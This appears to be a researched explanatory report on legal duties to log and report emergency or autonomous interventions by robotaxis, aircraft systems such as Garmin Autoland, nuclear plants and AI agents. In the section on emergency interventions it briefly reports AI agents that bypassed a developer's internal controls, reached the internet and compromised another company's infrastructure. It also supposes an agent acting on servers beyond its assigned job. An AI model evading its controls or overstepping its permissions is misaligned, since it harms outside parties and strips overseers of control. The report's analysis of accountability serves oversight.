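# Logging and reporting duties for AI systems that take emergency or autonomous interventions

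## What the duties are and whom they serve

Logging and reporting duties for AI systems are legal requirements to record what an automated system did and to tell someone about it afterwards. They matter most when the system acts before anyone can approve it, such as when a driverless car brakes for an obstacle or a software agent changes something on a computer without being asked. Some of these duties are decades old and others date from 2026.

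### One hard stop, three documents

In a hypothetical case, an empty driverless taxi in San Francisco brakes hard on an October evening in 2026, stops in a live traffic lane and cannot continue. A van hits it from behind, and an ambulance takes the van's driver to hospital.

The taxi's own system will already have written a log, a record of events that the system makes automatically as they happen. A good model for such a record is UN Regulation No. 157, which UNECE, the UN's Economic Commission for Europe, issued for cars that keep their lane by themselves with a driver aboard. Each car must carry a recorder called a Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD), which stores an entry for every event on a fixed list, with the date, the time to within a second and the software version. On that model the taxi's log would look roughly like this:

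- 2026/10/14, 17:42:08 (UTC−7): start of emergency manoeuvre
- 17:42:10: end of emergency manoeuvre
- 17:42:10: minimum risk manoeuvre engaged (the car brings itself to a safe stop)
- 17:42:13: involved in a detected collision

The company's engineers read this record first, and later anyone with the legal power to demand it. The regulation lists possible reasons for switching the system off or handing control back to the driver, but none for an emergency manoeuvre, so the four lines show that the taxi braked but not why. To find out why, a reader needs the sensor data. California DMV's *Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles* (2025) contains the state motor vehicle department's rules for driverless cars in commercial service. The rules, finalised in April 2026, require a separate recorder that captures at least the last 30 seconds of sensor data before a collision. The data must be read-only,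 and the company must keep it for three years.

The next step is the first notice, a short early message telling an authority or an affected party that something has happened. The *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* from NHTSA, the federal road-safety regulator, governs this step for road crashes in the United States. Because the van's driver went to hospital, the order, as amended in 2025, gives the company five days from learning of the crash to report it. The California DMV gets the same report. NHTSA staff use these reports to decide which crashes to examine more closely. Before the amendment, companies had one day to file the initial report on a crash like this and owed an updated one on the tenth day, as the law firm Sidley explains in *NHTSA Announces New Policies to Promote Autonomous Vehicles*.

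The follow-up report is a fuller account that the company sends later. In this case the DMV can demand one, and the company would then have to describe the incident in full, including everything that contributed to it, supply video and the software version, and explain what it has done to prevent a repeat. Officials use the report to decide whether the fleet can keep operating as before. Developers of AI models face similar requests. A 2025 draft of the EU's code of practice for such models, quoted in *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (2025), committed its signatories to reporting the chain of events behind a serious incident "as far as it is reconstructable" and analyzing its root cause.

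If the van had stopped in time, no crash report would be due. But if somebody had to retrieve the taxi or drive it away, the taxi's stop would still go into a quarterly table of "vehicle immobilizations", which the DMV would see on 31 December.

### Emergency interventions and unplanned actions

An emergency intervention is an action that an automated system takes immediately, without waiting for human approval, to prevent or limit harm. Examples include the taxi's braking and a chatbot's alert to a crisis service about a user who seems to be in danger. An unplanned action is one that an AI system takes on its own, with effects outside the system, and that its operator neither requested nor approved. For example, according to the Singapore news network CNA, OpenAI disclosed in July 2026 that AI agents had bypassed its internal controls, reached the open internet and compromised the infrastructure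 of Hugging Face, an AI startup.

The law often treats these differently because of what people agreed to beforehand. Nobody approves each instance of emergency braking, but engineers designed the function and regulators accepted it. Regulation No. 157 even lets the car override the driver during an emergency manoeuvre. The car may delay a command to switch the system off until the danger of collision has passed, and it may suppress steering or pedal inputs that would themselves cause a crash. California DMV's *Testing of Autonomous Vehicles*, the companion rules for test fleets, uses the term "minimal risk condition" for what designers aim at when a trip cannot continue, which is a stable stop that lowers the risk of a crash. No one gave comparable approval to an agent that broke into another company's servers, and such a break-in usually means that some control has failed.

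United States law is, if anything, stricter about recording welcome functions than faults. A developed body of vehicle rules covers emergency manoeuvres by cars, whereas CNA found no general duty on AI developers to disclose dangerous behaviour that has not yet caused concrete harm.

Outside observers can't always tell a justified intervention from a mistaken one. Workplace-injury data that TechCrunch examined in 2026 covered test drivers hurt by hard braking and swerving in robotaxis. According to SlashGear's *Robotaxis Are Leaving Test Drivers Beaten, Battered And Bruised*, a car from Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, braked so hard when it spotted children in its path that the test driver needed 175 days off work. That intervention looks justified, even though it injured the driver. BGR's *Waymo And Zoox Robotaxi Test Drivers Left Injured From Self-Driving Cars* describes another driver,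 in Phoenix, who could not work for more than 150 days after an unexplained braking event, and drivers at the rival firm Zoox who said their cars had braked for debris that did not exist. These events feel the same to the person in the seat. California's form for hard braking by test vehicles therefore has a field for the type of object the system perceived, and one of the permitted answers is "no recognized object".

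The categories can also overlap. If a software agent cuts off a server to halt an attack, and its operator never gave it that job, the act is both an emergency intervention and an unplanned action. In either category, the people affected had no chance to consent. Neither the van's driver nor Hugging Face agreed to what happened to them, the taxi's stop in one case and the intrusion in the other. Any scrutiny therefore has to come afterwards, and its quality is limited by the quality of the record.

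### What a record or report is for

Some people need the information immediately because they can still act on it. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, Waymo's cars stopped 1,593 times for two minutes or more, and one emergency dispatcher who called the company waited on hold for 53 minutes, according to the California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle’s April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026). Since 1 July 2026, companies running driverless cars in California have had to answer such calls within 30 seconds.

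Judging whether an act was justified requires more complete evidence, which takes longer to gather. In October 2023, a car from Cruise, General Motors' robotaxi company, dragged a pedestrian 20 feet after a human driver knocked the person into its path. According to the California State Assembly paper, the DMV revoked Cruise's permit after claims that the company had paused its video of the crash before it showed the dragging.

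People who suffer harm also need evidence to claim compensation. The van's driver would want to prove that the taxi was driving itself and show how it behaved in the seconds before impact. California separately requires the manufacturer to show that it could pay a court judgment for injury or damage. In minutes carried by GlobalAutoRegs, the UN working party on automated vehicles describes the DSSAD's main objective as monitoring safety and identifying when the automated system was in control, and accepts liability as one possible further use.

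Learning is the purpose with the best-known success. *From Incidents to Insights* (2025) describes how commercial aviation became much safer over decades, which safety researchers attribute largely to shared incident databases built on investigations by specialist teams. AI also has incident databases, but it lacks specialist teams to investigate the incidents.

A single report rarely serves all of these equally well. An accountability report lets someone with authority judge whether an act was justified and who is responsible for it. A learning report helps people find hazards and prevent repetition, but it often works only if the person reporting has some protection. NASA's aviation reporting system, for instance, takes reports in confidence. People disagree about how far to keep the two kinds of report apart. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (2026) still lists as unsolved the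 more basic question of what purposes incident reports should serve and what information they would need to serve them.

### Who owes what to whom

The provider is the organisation that develops an AI system or model, or has it developed, and offers it under its own name. The operator is the organisation running the system when it acts. The EU AI Act, the European Union's main law on AI, calls the operator the deployer. A robotaxi company is often both provider and operator, and California's rules call it the "manufacturer". With AI agents, the provider and operator tend to be different organisations. A bank, for example, may run an agent on a model that another company built, and each then holds part of the evidence. Outsiders hold very little. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* points out that the public databases depend on news articles and voluntary submissions, while developers and deployers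 can collect comprehensive data about their own systems.

An affected third party is anyone outside those organisations who is affected by the act, such as the van's driver or Hugging Face. Third parties seldom have to report. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) observes that mandatory duties typically fall on businesses, while users and the public may report voluntarily. But the DMV may demand information from a manufacturer based on a credible account from a member of the public, including one on a public website.

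The regulator receives the reports and can act on them. In California, the Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) can now cut a fleet's size or hours of operation, whereas before it could only suspend or revoke the permit. An investigator reconstructs what happened and may work for the regulator, a separate body such as the US National Transportation Safety Board, or the company itself. The last arrangement is common but has a weakness, because the company is examining its own conduct with evidence that it alone controls.

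Today's duties all fall on people and companies; the AI system only produces the record. For example, since 1 July 2026, a California police officer who sees a driverless car break a traffic rule has been able to issue a notice to the manufacturer, because there is no driver to ticket. The manufacturer must pass the notice or its details to the DMV within 72 hours, or within 24 if the officer marks it for priority review. The car supplies sensor data and a log, but the company must certify that the recorder exists, file the reports on time and take responsibility for their contents. A private owner of such a car has no reporting duty under NHTSA's order.

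### No single law

The duties come from separate vehicle, aviation, nuclear, AI and consumer rules, each with its own trigger. For road vehicles, the trigger is usually a crash or a blocked lane. Road-vehicle rules are still spreading, and *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (UN News, 2026) reports that the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted its first global rules for fully driverless systems only in June 2026. Aviation and nuclear rules apply to people who depart from a procedure in an emergency. The EU AI Act requires reports of a "serious incident", while California's SB 53, a law on large AI developers, requires reports of a "critical safety incident", and the two terms cover different events.

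General business law covers some of the rest. CNA explains that in the United States, a public company must disclose a cybersecurity incident within four business days if it judges the incident material to investors. State laws require notice to individuals when a breach exposes certain kinds of personal information. The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, can pursue a company that misrepresents how safe its AI is.

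These business-law triggers do not depend on how alarming the system's behaviour was. If an agent breaks into an outside server and customer data leaks, its developer may have to send several notices. But CNA found that if the developer's own staff catch similar behaviour in a test and nobody is harmed, the company may have no clear obligation to make it public. Similarly, suppose the taxi brakes hard for an object that was never there, the van behind stops in time, and the taxi drives on by itself after a minute. California requires hard-braking reports only from test fleets, and a stop that the car ends unaided does not count as an immobilization. The operator of a taxi in commercial service therefore does not have to report the event unless someone complains and the DMV asks about it.

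## Reporting a departure from the rules in an emergency

Pilots and reactor crews are allowed to break a rule when following it would be dangerous, but they may then have to explain themselves to a regulator. This is the oldest form of the duty to report an emergency intervention, and it was written with human decisions in mind. Machines now carry out some of the same interventions, so the rules for cockpits and control rooms are a good test of what a reporting duty can still achieve when no person made the decision.

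### Emergencies in the air

In the United States, 14 CFR 91.3, *Responsibility and authority of the pilot in command* (eCFR), lets the pilot in command deviate from any of the general flight rules as far as required to meet an in-flight emergency that needs immediate action. The pilot must send a written report of the deviation if the Administrator of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) asks for one. *Legal Briefing*, from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association (AOPA), points out that the reporting requirement applies only if there was both an emergency and a deviation. A pilot who lands safely after an engine failure without breaking any rule therefore has nothing to report under section 91.3.

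The same flight can trigger other duties. Section 91.123 (*Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions*, eCFR) covers a pilot's duties to air traffic control (ATC). Section 107.21 gives the remote pilot of a small drone the same emergency authority as section 91.3 and requires the same report on request. Part 830 of Title 49 contains the notification rules of the National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), which investigates accidents. The table shows Part 830 as it stood in 2025.

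| Rule | What triggers the duty | Who must ask | Who receives the report | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14 CFR 91.3(c) | Pilot breaks a flight rule in an emergency | FAA Administrator | FAA Administrator | None stated |
| 14 CFR 91.123(c) | Pilot departs from an ATC clearance or instruction in an emergency, or to follow a collision-avoidance alert | Nobody | ATC | As soon as possible |
| 14 CFR 91.123(d) | ATC gives the flight priority in an emergency | ATC | Manager of the ATC facility | 48 hours |
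| 14 CFR 107.21 | Drone pilot breaks a drone rule in an emergency | FAA Administrator | FAA Administrator | None stated |
| 49 CFR 830.5 | On an instrument flight plan, following a collision-avoidance alert was necessary to avert a substantial risk of collision | Nobody | NTSB | Immediately |

Controllers need to know immediately because they are keeping other aircraft clear of the path they expected this one to take. The report to the Administrator can wait, since by then the only question is whether the pilot was right. The 48-hour report is unusual because a pilot can owe it without having broken any rule. The text is unclear about whether the 48 hours run from the emergency or from the request, so a careful pilot would count from the emergency. Pilots can also file a confidential safety report, but it does not replace any of these reports.

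The two main rules are stable. Section 91.123 was last amended in 1995, and the reporting clause of section 91.3 still reads as it did when AOPA quoted it in 2001.

The 1995 amendment concerned the traffic alert and collision avoidance system (TCAS), a machine that tracks nearby aircraft and issues a "resolution advisory" when one comes too close. The advisory tells the pilot to climb or descend, which can contradict a controller's instruction. The FAA (1995) was responding to a petition from the Air Transport Association, an airline trade body, which argued that an advisory is not the same as an emergency. Under the old wording, a pilot who followed an advisory might have had to show that an emergency existed. Now the advisory is a sufficient reason by itself, and the pilot only has to tell ATC about the deviation.

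The law already lets a pilot break an instruction on the basis of a machine's output. It can do so because regulators approved the equipment beforehand and a pilot still flies the manoeuvre and makes the radio call. The NTSB's rule covers only the most important alerts and requires the aircraft's operator, rather than the pilot, to notify the NTSB of them.

### Setting aside a reactor's licence conditions

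A nuclear plant's licence includes technical specifications, which are binding limits on how the plant may run. In 1982 the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) proposed letting plants depart from them in an emergency. The NRC (1982) explained that licence holders had been reluctant to take some emergency actions. Keeping to the limits could therefore have made an accident worse.

Under 10 CFR 50.54(x), a nuclear plant may take reasonable action that departs from its licence if the action is immediately needed to protect public health and safety, and no action within the licence that would protect people adequately or equally well is "immediately apparent". This test is stricter than the pilot's rule, and eCFR gives the same test for plants licensed under Part 53, the NRC's newer framework for reactors. Section 50.54(y) adds that at least a licensed senior operator, meaning an individual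 with a control-room licence rather than the company that runs the plant, must approve the departure before it happens. Part 53 also lets a "generally licensed reactor operator", a new category of licence, give the approval.

The plant can depart from the rules under section 50.54(x) without first getting the NRC's permission, but only in a real emergency. The NRC's *Notices of Enforcement Discretion for Operating Reactors and Gaseous Diffusion Plants* covers cases where following a technical specification would force a shutdown that brings no safety benefit. Because nobody is in danger in these cases, the plant cannot invoke section 50.54(x) and has to rely on the NRC to decide not to enforce the requirement.

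After departing from the rules in an emergency, the plant must tell the NRC as soon as practical and within one hour. It must also submit a written report within 60 days.

### An automatic shutdown, hour by hour

A nuclear plant has to report an automatic reactor shutdown, although the shutdown system is part of the approved design and its use is not a departure from the licence. The reporting rules are 10 CFR 50.72 (*Immediate notification requirements for operating nuclear power reactors*, eCFR) and 10 CFR 50.73 (*Licensee event report system*, eCFR).

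Suppose that a reactor is at full power early on Thursday 12 November 2026 when an instrument shows low water in a steam generator.

- 02:10: The reactor protection system inserts the control rods and stops the chain reaction. The auxiliary feedwater pumps, which supply the steam generators when the normal supply fails, also start automatically.
- 02:25: The crew decides that the event does not fit any of the emergency classes in the plant's emergency plan. If it had declared one, it would have had to notify state or local agencies and then the NRC immediately afterwards, no more than an hour after the declaration.
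- 06:10: This is the latest time for a call to the NRC Operations Center about the shutdown, four hours after it happened.
- 10:10: This is the latest time to report that the pumps started, unless the crew already covered it in the earlier call.
- 11 January 2027: The written report is due, 60 days after the plant discovered the event.

The first stage continues after the call. While the event lasts, the plant must immediately report any worsening, the results of its assessments, whether its response is working, and any plant behaviour it does not understand. If the NRC asks, the plant must also keep a line open continuously. The duty to report behaviour that is not yet understood is worth copying for AI systems, because a company that waits until it can explain an intervention may delay its report for a long time.

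The written follow-up report must be detailed enough for someone who knows nuclear plants but has never seen this one to understand the whole event. It covers the state of the plant beforehand, the times, the cause of each equipment failure or human error if known, and which safety systems responded automatically and which a person started. It gives the maker and model of each failed component. It must also include an assessment of the available backup, the planned corrective steps, and references to earlier similar events at the plant.

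Suppose instead that the water level was normal and the instrument had failed. The shutdown was a mistake, but the plant must still call within four hours and send the written report. Section 50.72 covers any activation of the protection system while the reactor is critical (sustaining a chain reaction), except during planned sequences such as tests. For the pumps, the eight-hour call is due only if a genuine signal started them, and after a false start the plant may phone the NRC within 60 days instead of sending a written report. Nuclear regulators therefore hear about a mistaken shutdown the same day, whereas a commercial robotaxi's phantom braking in California can go unreported.

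Regulators don't want every event reported. NRC's *Reporting Requirements for Nuclear Power Reactors and Independent Spent Fuel Storage Installations* (2000) was meant to eliminate reports of events with little safety significance. It kept reports of events where the NRC might need to act to maintain or improve safety, or to respond to heightened public concern.

A plant has one hour to call the NRC after its crew sets aside a licence limit, but four hours after an automatic shutdown. The rules include no reason for the difference, but a likely one is that a shutdown takes the plant towards a condition its designers planned for, while an emergency departure takes it outside limits that the NRC had reviewed. By the same reasoning, an AI system's unplanned action should be reported sooner than an emergency intervention that works as designed.

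These deadlines may soon change. As of July 2026, section 50.72 was last amended in 2023 and section 50.73 in 2007. In September 2026 the NRC proposed a broad revision of its reactor rules. *Nuclear Reactor Regulation Overhaul Proposed* (gHale, 2026) reports that the revision would update the requirements for reporting non-emergency events, which include automatic shutdowns, and reduce routine reporting and record-keeping. *Expected NRC Executive Order 14300 Rulemaking Timeline* (Nuclear Innovation Alliance, 2026) gives 31 March 2027 as the expected date of the final rule. Plants under Part 53, which became final on 30 March 2026, have their own versions of both duties, set out in *Immediate notification requirements for operating commercial nuclear plants* (eCFR) and a separate *Licensee event report system*. The latter keeps the 60-day written report for an automatic shutdown of a critical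 reactor, even if the shutdown was a mistake.

### What a justification must show

Together, the pilot's rule and the nuclear rule allow a departure only if danger was imminent, no lawful action would have been adequate, the departure went no further than necessary, and an identifiable person decided on it. The pilot's rule (Section 91.3) does not mention alternatives, but a pilot who had a safe and lawful option would struggle to show that the emergency required a departure. The nuclear rule sets no explicit limit on how far a departure may go, though it allows only "reasonable" action.

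To judge whether danger was imminent, an investigator can ask a pilot what the pilot saw and believed. For an automated system, the investigator needs the readings the system received and the threshold or rule that triggered it, plus independent evidence of what was really happening. The case of the faulty water-level instrument shows why both the system's records and the independent evidence matter. The shutdown was correct given the readings the system received, but it was unnecessary. If a log holds only the system's conclusion ("low water level"), an investigator can't tell from it whether the water was really low or the instrument was faulty.

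**No adequate lawful alternative.** The nuclear test allows for people under pressure by excusing a crew for missing an option that was not immediately apparent. This allowance fits software badly. Some automated systems compare many possible actions in a fraction of a second, and their logs should show which lawful options they considered and why they rejected them. Other systems have only one response. A reactor protection system, for example, does not compare a shutdown with milder actions, so it has no alternatives to log. The engineers who gave it a single response and the regulator who accepted the design should then answer the question about alternatives, using evidence from the design documents rather than the log.

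An emergency intervention should go no further than necessary. If a software agent detects an attack on one server and disconnects a company's entire network when isolating that server would have been enough, it has gone too far, even though the danger was real. To judge this, an investigator has to know what the action affected, when it began and ended, and when a person could have taken back control. The last matters because an intervention that was proportionate for ten seconds may be excessive after an hour if nobody could switch it off. Similar questions arise when a driverless car breaks a traffic rule to avoid a crash.

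The requirement for a **named decision-maker** is the hardest element to carry over to AI systems. Section 91.3 makes the pilot in command directly responsible for the flight. The nuclear rule requires a licensed person to approve the departure beforehand, so an automated system that set aside a licence condition by itself would break the rule even if its reasons were good.

For automatic shutdowns, the nuclear rules don't require the written report to identify who decided. The report must give the name and telephone number of someone at the company who knows about the event and can answer questions, and the company must file it whether a person or a machine acted. This ensures that someone can explain the event, but it doesn't establish who is to blame. An accountability report on an AI system would need more. It could name the person who approved the function and its limits, and anyone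 who could have stopped it at the time. If nobody could have, the report should state that, because someone also decided to let the system operate without anyone able to stop it.

Regulators now face this problem. In 2026 the NRC proposed a separate licensing framework for microreactors, some of which are transportable. It asked for comments on remote and autonomous operation, among other subjects, according to National Law Review's *NRC Proposes New Licensing Framework for Microreactors*. The Nuclear Innovation Alliance expects the final rule on 26 January 2027.

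It could also be unclear who must report a drone's departure from the rules. Section 107.21 requires reports from the "remote pilot in command". The FAA's August 2025 proposal for routine flights beyond the operator's sight, known as Part 108, would replace the traditional pilot with an operations supervisor and flight coordinators, and put responsibility mainly on the company. Companies planning such flights should check the reporting provisions of Part 108 and not assume that section 107.21 covers them.

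### The first Autoland emergency landing

On 20 December 2025, a twin-engine Beechcraft King Air landed itself at Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport near Denver with two conscious pilots aboard. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) describes the landing as the first in-service activation of Garmin's Autoland, a system that chooses an airport, flies there, lands and shuts down the engines. A pilot or passenger can start it with a button. It also starts automatically if the pilot stops interacting with the aircraft for a certain time, or if the cabin loses pressure.

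The plane had left Aspen with no passengers and was climbing through 23,000 feet when it rapidly lost cabin pressure. The pilots put on oxygen masks, and the emergency systems engaged. AvBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes (Updated)* reports that in this situation the aircraft first descends to 15,000 feet, then begins the landing sequence if the pilots do not intervene. The pilots did not intervene, so the landing sequence began.

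Autoland broadcast messages on the emergency frequency and the tower's frequency. In a recording of the tower frequency, an automated voice gives part of the plane's registration, the words "pilot incapacitation", the plane's position, the runway it will use and the time to landing (19 minutes). The controller told another pilot that the King Air had no radio, cleared the King Air to land on any runway, and closed the airport to other traffic. A corporate pilot who had just taken off told AIN that he also heard a King Air crew member, apparently speaking through an oxygen mask, report the loss of pressure on the emergency frequency. The crew member made only a couple of calls.

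Jalopnik's *Autoland Emergency System Sees First Practical Use As Plane Loses Pressurization* (2025) reproduces a fire department's list of the vehicles two departments sent to the airport. AvBrief cites a local television report that the fire department was puzzled afterwards because neither man needed treatment.

The broadcast was mostly very good as a first notice. It gave controllers the aircraft's position and its landing place and time, which was enough for them to clear the runway. But the statement that the pilots could not fly was false. Ryan reports in *Garmin Autoland Activation Was Crew Decision* that the head of the charter company, Buffalo River Aviation, blamed the automated messages for early reports that the crew was unable to fly. The systems had detected a loss of cabin pressure, but the automated voice announced a conclusion about the pilots. A message that reported the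 pressure loss and said the pilots' state was unknown would have prompted much the same response without putting an error on the record. The error could also have mattered legally, because Part 830 requires immediate notice to the NTSB when illness or injury leaves a required crew member unable to fly.

Buffalo River Aviation later relied expressly on section 91.3 to justify leaving the system on. It said the pilots had used their emergency authority to do so while they monitored the system, ready to take over if it malfunctioned. Its reasons included cloud, mountains, icing, the unknown cause of the pressure loss and the "all-or-nothing" design of the emergency systems.

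This covers the danger well but is weaker on alternatives. One commenter under Ryan's article argued that lower ground to the west would have allowed a faster descent, and that the plane instead spent about ten minutes at 18,000 feet with no cabin pressure. The claim is unverified, and a company statement cannot settle it, but flight data could. The extent of the departure is also difficult to judge, because the system works all-or-nothing and the pilots could not accept the descent and refuse the rest.

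The system engaged automatically, and the pilots then chose not to disengage it. Humans made only the second of these decisions, and the company's appeal to section 91.3 covers only that one. Whether the system should have engaged when it did is a question about Garmin's design and the FAA's approval of it.

The FAA said it was investigating but would not say what. The NTSB said only that it was collecting information to determine whether the event met its criteria for an investigation. Some social media posts questioned whether there had been an emergency, and Garmin did not answer AvBrief's questions about the posts.

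Because controllers had closed the airport for the flight, the manager of the ATC facility was entitled to a detailed report within 48 hours if ATC asked for one. If the crew had broken a flight rule, the Administrator could have asked for another report. But none of the aviation duties in the table applies just because an emergency landing system has taken over an aircraft. By contrast, a reactor's automatic shutdown always requires a call and a written report, even if nobody asks for them.

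That gap will matter more if a pilot really is incapacitated. *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland* (Daleo, 2026) counted only one recorded real-world activation as of October 2026, but the system is spreading and any passenger can start it. Section 91.3 requires the report from the pilot in command, who might be in hospital or dead. It does not require one from the passenger who pressed the button, or from the aircraft's owner and the system's manufacturer, who would hold the data giving the best account of the flight.

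## Recording and reporting emergency manoeuvres by automated vehicles

Rules for automated cars rely less on the person in the seat than the rule for pilots does. UN rules require the manufacturer to fit a recorder, and American rules require companies to send the reports. But different events trigger the two duties, so a car can keep a full log of an emergency manoeuvre that no regulator hears about.

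### What the recorder has to store

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) applies to cars that keep their lane by themselves at up to 130 km/h, on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between opposing traffic. The Data Storage System for Automated Driving (DSSAD) in such a car must record 16 kinds of event.

| Subject | Occurrences the DSSAD must flag |
|---|---|
| Who is driving | System activated; system deactivated; transition demand (the car asks the driver to take over); driver's input reduced or suppressed |
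| Emergencies | Start of an emergency manoeuvre; end of an emergency manoeuvre; start of a minimum risk manoeuvre |
| Crashes | Collision detected; trigger signal for the event data recorder |
| Faults | Severe failure of the lane-keeping system; severe failure of the vehicle |
| Lane changes | Start, end and abandonment of a lane change; start and end of an intentional lane crossing |

The event data recorder is a separate device that saves measurements such as speed and braking around an impact.

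Each entry holds a flag for the occurrence, the date, the time and time zone, the software version and sometimes a reason. The regulation lists four reasons for deactivation: use of the off switch, or an override by steering, accelerator or brake. It lists eight for a transition demand, including a planned motorway exit and an unbuckled driver. The recorder can leave out most routine lane changes unless a more serious event follows, such as a collision within 30 seconds.

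An emergency manoeuvre is the system's response to an imminent collision risk, which means a collision that the car could not avoid by braking at less than 5 m/s². At that rate, a car travelling at 100 km/h needs about 77 metres to stop. If gentler braking would have been enough, the event is ordinary driving and the log has no emergency entry for it.

The clock may be wrong by up to one second in either direction. This hardly matters within a single car's log, because the error shifts neighbouring entries together. It matters more when an investigator compares logs from two cars, whose clocks could differ by up to two seconds. At 130 km/h, a car travels about 72 metres in that time.

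The regulation requires the manufacturer to document how much its recorder holds but does not set a capacity. A footnote gives 2,500 timestamps as the equivalent of six months' use, or about 14 a day. Once the memory is full, new entries overwrite the oldest, so an injured driver or an insurer who may need the log should ask for it early.

The entries must survive a crash of the severity used in standard impact tests, and an investigator must be able to read them through the car's diagnostic port. National law determines who may read them. It can also require dates and clock times to be removed when someone retrieves the entries together with the event data recorder's measurements. The investigator then sees only how many seconds before the trigger each event happened. The regulation requires "adequate protection against manipulation" but leaves the method to the manufacturer.

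### One emergency stop, line by line

Suppose that a car is driving itself on a German motorway on 18 November 2026 when a lorry ahead sheds part of its load. The car brakes hard. The startled driver jerks the wheel towards an occupied lane, and the car suppresses the input. It misses the load and asks the driver to take over, but the driver does not respond, so the car brings itself to a stop. The DSSAD's entries might look like this, each with the same date and software version:

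| Time (UTC+1) | Occurrence | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 07:31:05 | System activated | – |
| 07:52:40 | Start of emergency manoeuvre | – |
| 07:52:41 | Driver's input reduced or suppressed | – |
| 07:52:43 | End of emergency manoeuvre | – |
| 07:52:44 | Transition demand | Unplanned event |
| 07:52:55 | Minimum risk manoeuvre engaged | – |
| 07:54:20 | System deactivated | Driver used the off switch |

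An investigator can see from the log that the system was driving when the danger arose, that the emergency manoeuvre lasted about three seconds, and that the driver had about 11 seconds to respond before the car began to stop by itself. The entry at 07:52:41 deserves the closest look because it records the system overriding the driver, but it does not show whether the driver used the wheel or a pedal, or how hard.

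As with the San Francisco taxi, the log does not show why the car braked. The event data recorder probably would not have triggered either, because nothing hit the car.

### What the 2026 UN rules add

The two sets of rules that the UN's vehicle-standards forum adopted in June 2026 go further. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicle types before sale, and covers cars, buses, lorries and some light four-wheeled vehicles. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (GTR 26) is a parallel text under a related treaty, to which the United States belongs.

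Both build on a fuller version of the DSSAD. GlobalAutoRegs' *DSSAD guidance document*, a summary on a site that tracks vehicle regulation, describes two layers of data. The first is a list of time-stamped events, as in Regulation 157, extended to include leaving the conditions the system was designed for and falling back to a safe stop. The second is time-series data, a continuous record of the car's motion and sensor information around a triggering event. *Preparing for UN ADS regulation*, from the British transport research body TRL, explains that the second layer lets regulators compare what the system did with what it should have done.

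The time-series data include images. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a May 2026 amendment to the GTR that would require images from seven seconds before the trigger to seven seconds after it. The group responsible for recorders had agreed on the same interval for the UN Regulation in April, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The working party on automated vehicles then adopted revised amendments to both texts and sent them to the forum for the June vote.

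In the motorway case, 14 seconds of images should show whether there was a load on the road. Whether the car would keep them depends on what counts as a trigger. The guidance gives collisions as its example. If only collisions count, a successful emergency stop will produce time-stamped entries but no images.

The new rules also require manufacturers to report events after a vehicle is in use. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE GRVA adopts draft global regulation on automated driving systems* describes the duty in the draft GTR as covering "critical and significant occurrences". Session minutes in GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft* (2026) record that Japan's co-chair of the drafting group, presenting the texts in March 2026, said they rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its written safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass-or-fail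 tests. Reports therefore matter more than they would under older vehicle rules, because a regulator who has approved a car largely on the strength of the manufacturer's argument needs to find out whether that argument holds on the road.

The June amendments changed the data-recording specifications, among other things, so a manufacturer preparing for approval should take the image interval, the definition of each class of occurrence and the reporting deadlines from the adopted text rather than from a draft or summary.

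Neither text binds manufacturers yet. The United Nations (2026) notified member countries on 30 July 2026 that Regulation 185 will count as adopted and enter into force after six months unless more than a fifth of them object. That would be about 30 January 2027. A GTR has no direct effect on companies. According to NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026), each signatory is expected to start its own national process for incorporating all or part of the GTR, and must notify the forum if it decides that it cannot.

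In October 2026 the UK presented the drafting group with a list of unsettled questions about emergency stops, including what a manufacturer must record and report after a car has reached its fallback stop. In the same session, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, Japan noted that some newer cars use a single AI model for everything from perception to the driving decision, which makes it difficult to trace the root cause of an accident. For such a car, images and measurements can show what was in front of it and how it moved, but may not explain why it braked.

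### Crash reports in the United States

The federal duty in the United States is to report crashes. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) took effect on 16 June 2025 and runs for three years from its issue in April 2025. It applies only to companies that NHTSA has served with it, which numbered 106 in March 2026.

A crash is reportable only if the automation was engaged at some point from 30 seconds before the crash began until it ended. The 30-second window covers crashes in which the system hands back control just before impact. The company's reporting duties then depend on the outcome and the type of system. The order uses the term "automated driving system" for a system that can do all the driving, at least in some conditions. "Level 2" driver assistance steers and controls speed while a human driver stays fully engaged.

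| Outcome | Automated driving system | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, airbag deployment, or a pedestrian, cyclist or similar road user struck | 5 calendar days | 5 calendar days |
| Vehicle towed away, none of the above | 5 calendar days | No report |
| Damage above $1,000, none of the above | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Damage of $1,000 or less, and the automated car struck something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the next month | No report |
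| Damage of $1,000 or less, and another vehicle struck the automated car | No report | No report |
| Emergency manoeuvre, no impact | No report | No report |

The second-to-last row matters for emergency braking because a car that stops suddenly is likely to be the one that gets hit. If a robotaxi brakes for an object that isn't there and the car behind taps its bumper, nobody has to report the collision to NHTSA.

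In other respects, the order covers more than its name suggests. A car can be "involved" in a crash without touching anything if its braking or steering contributed, or allegedly contributed, to someone else's impact. If a robotaxi stops abruptly and the van behind swerves into a parked car, causing $3,000 of damage, the robotaxi company must report the crash. The company has notice, and the reporting period starts, as soon as it receives information from any source, including a news story or a lawsuit, even if it has not yet investigated or verified the facts.

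The San Francisco taxi crash happened on Wednesday 14 October 2026. If the company learned of it that day, its report was due on Monday 19 October, because weekends do not extend the five-day deadline. If nobody had needed treatment and both vehicles had driven away with $2,000 of damage, the monthly deadline would have applied instead. The report would then have been due on Monday 16 November, because the usual deadline of 15 November fell on a Sunday.

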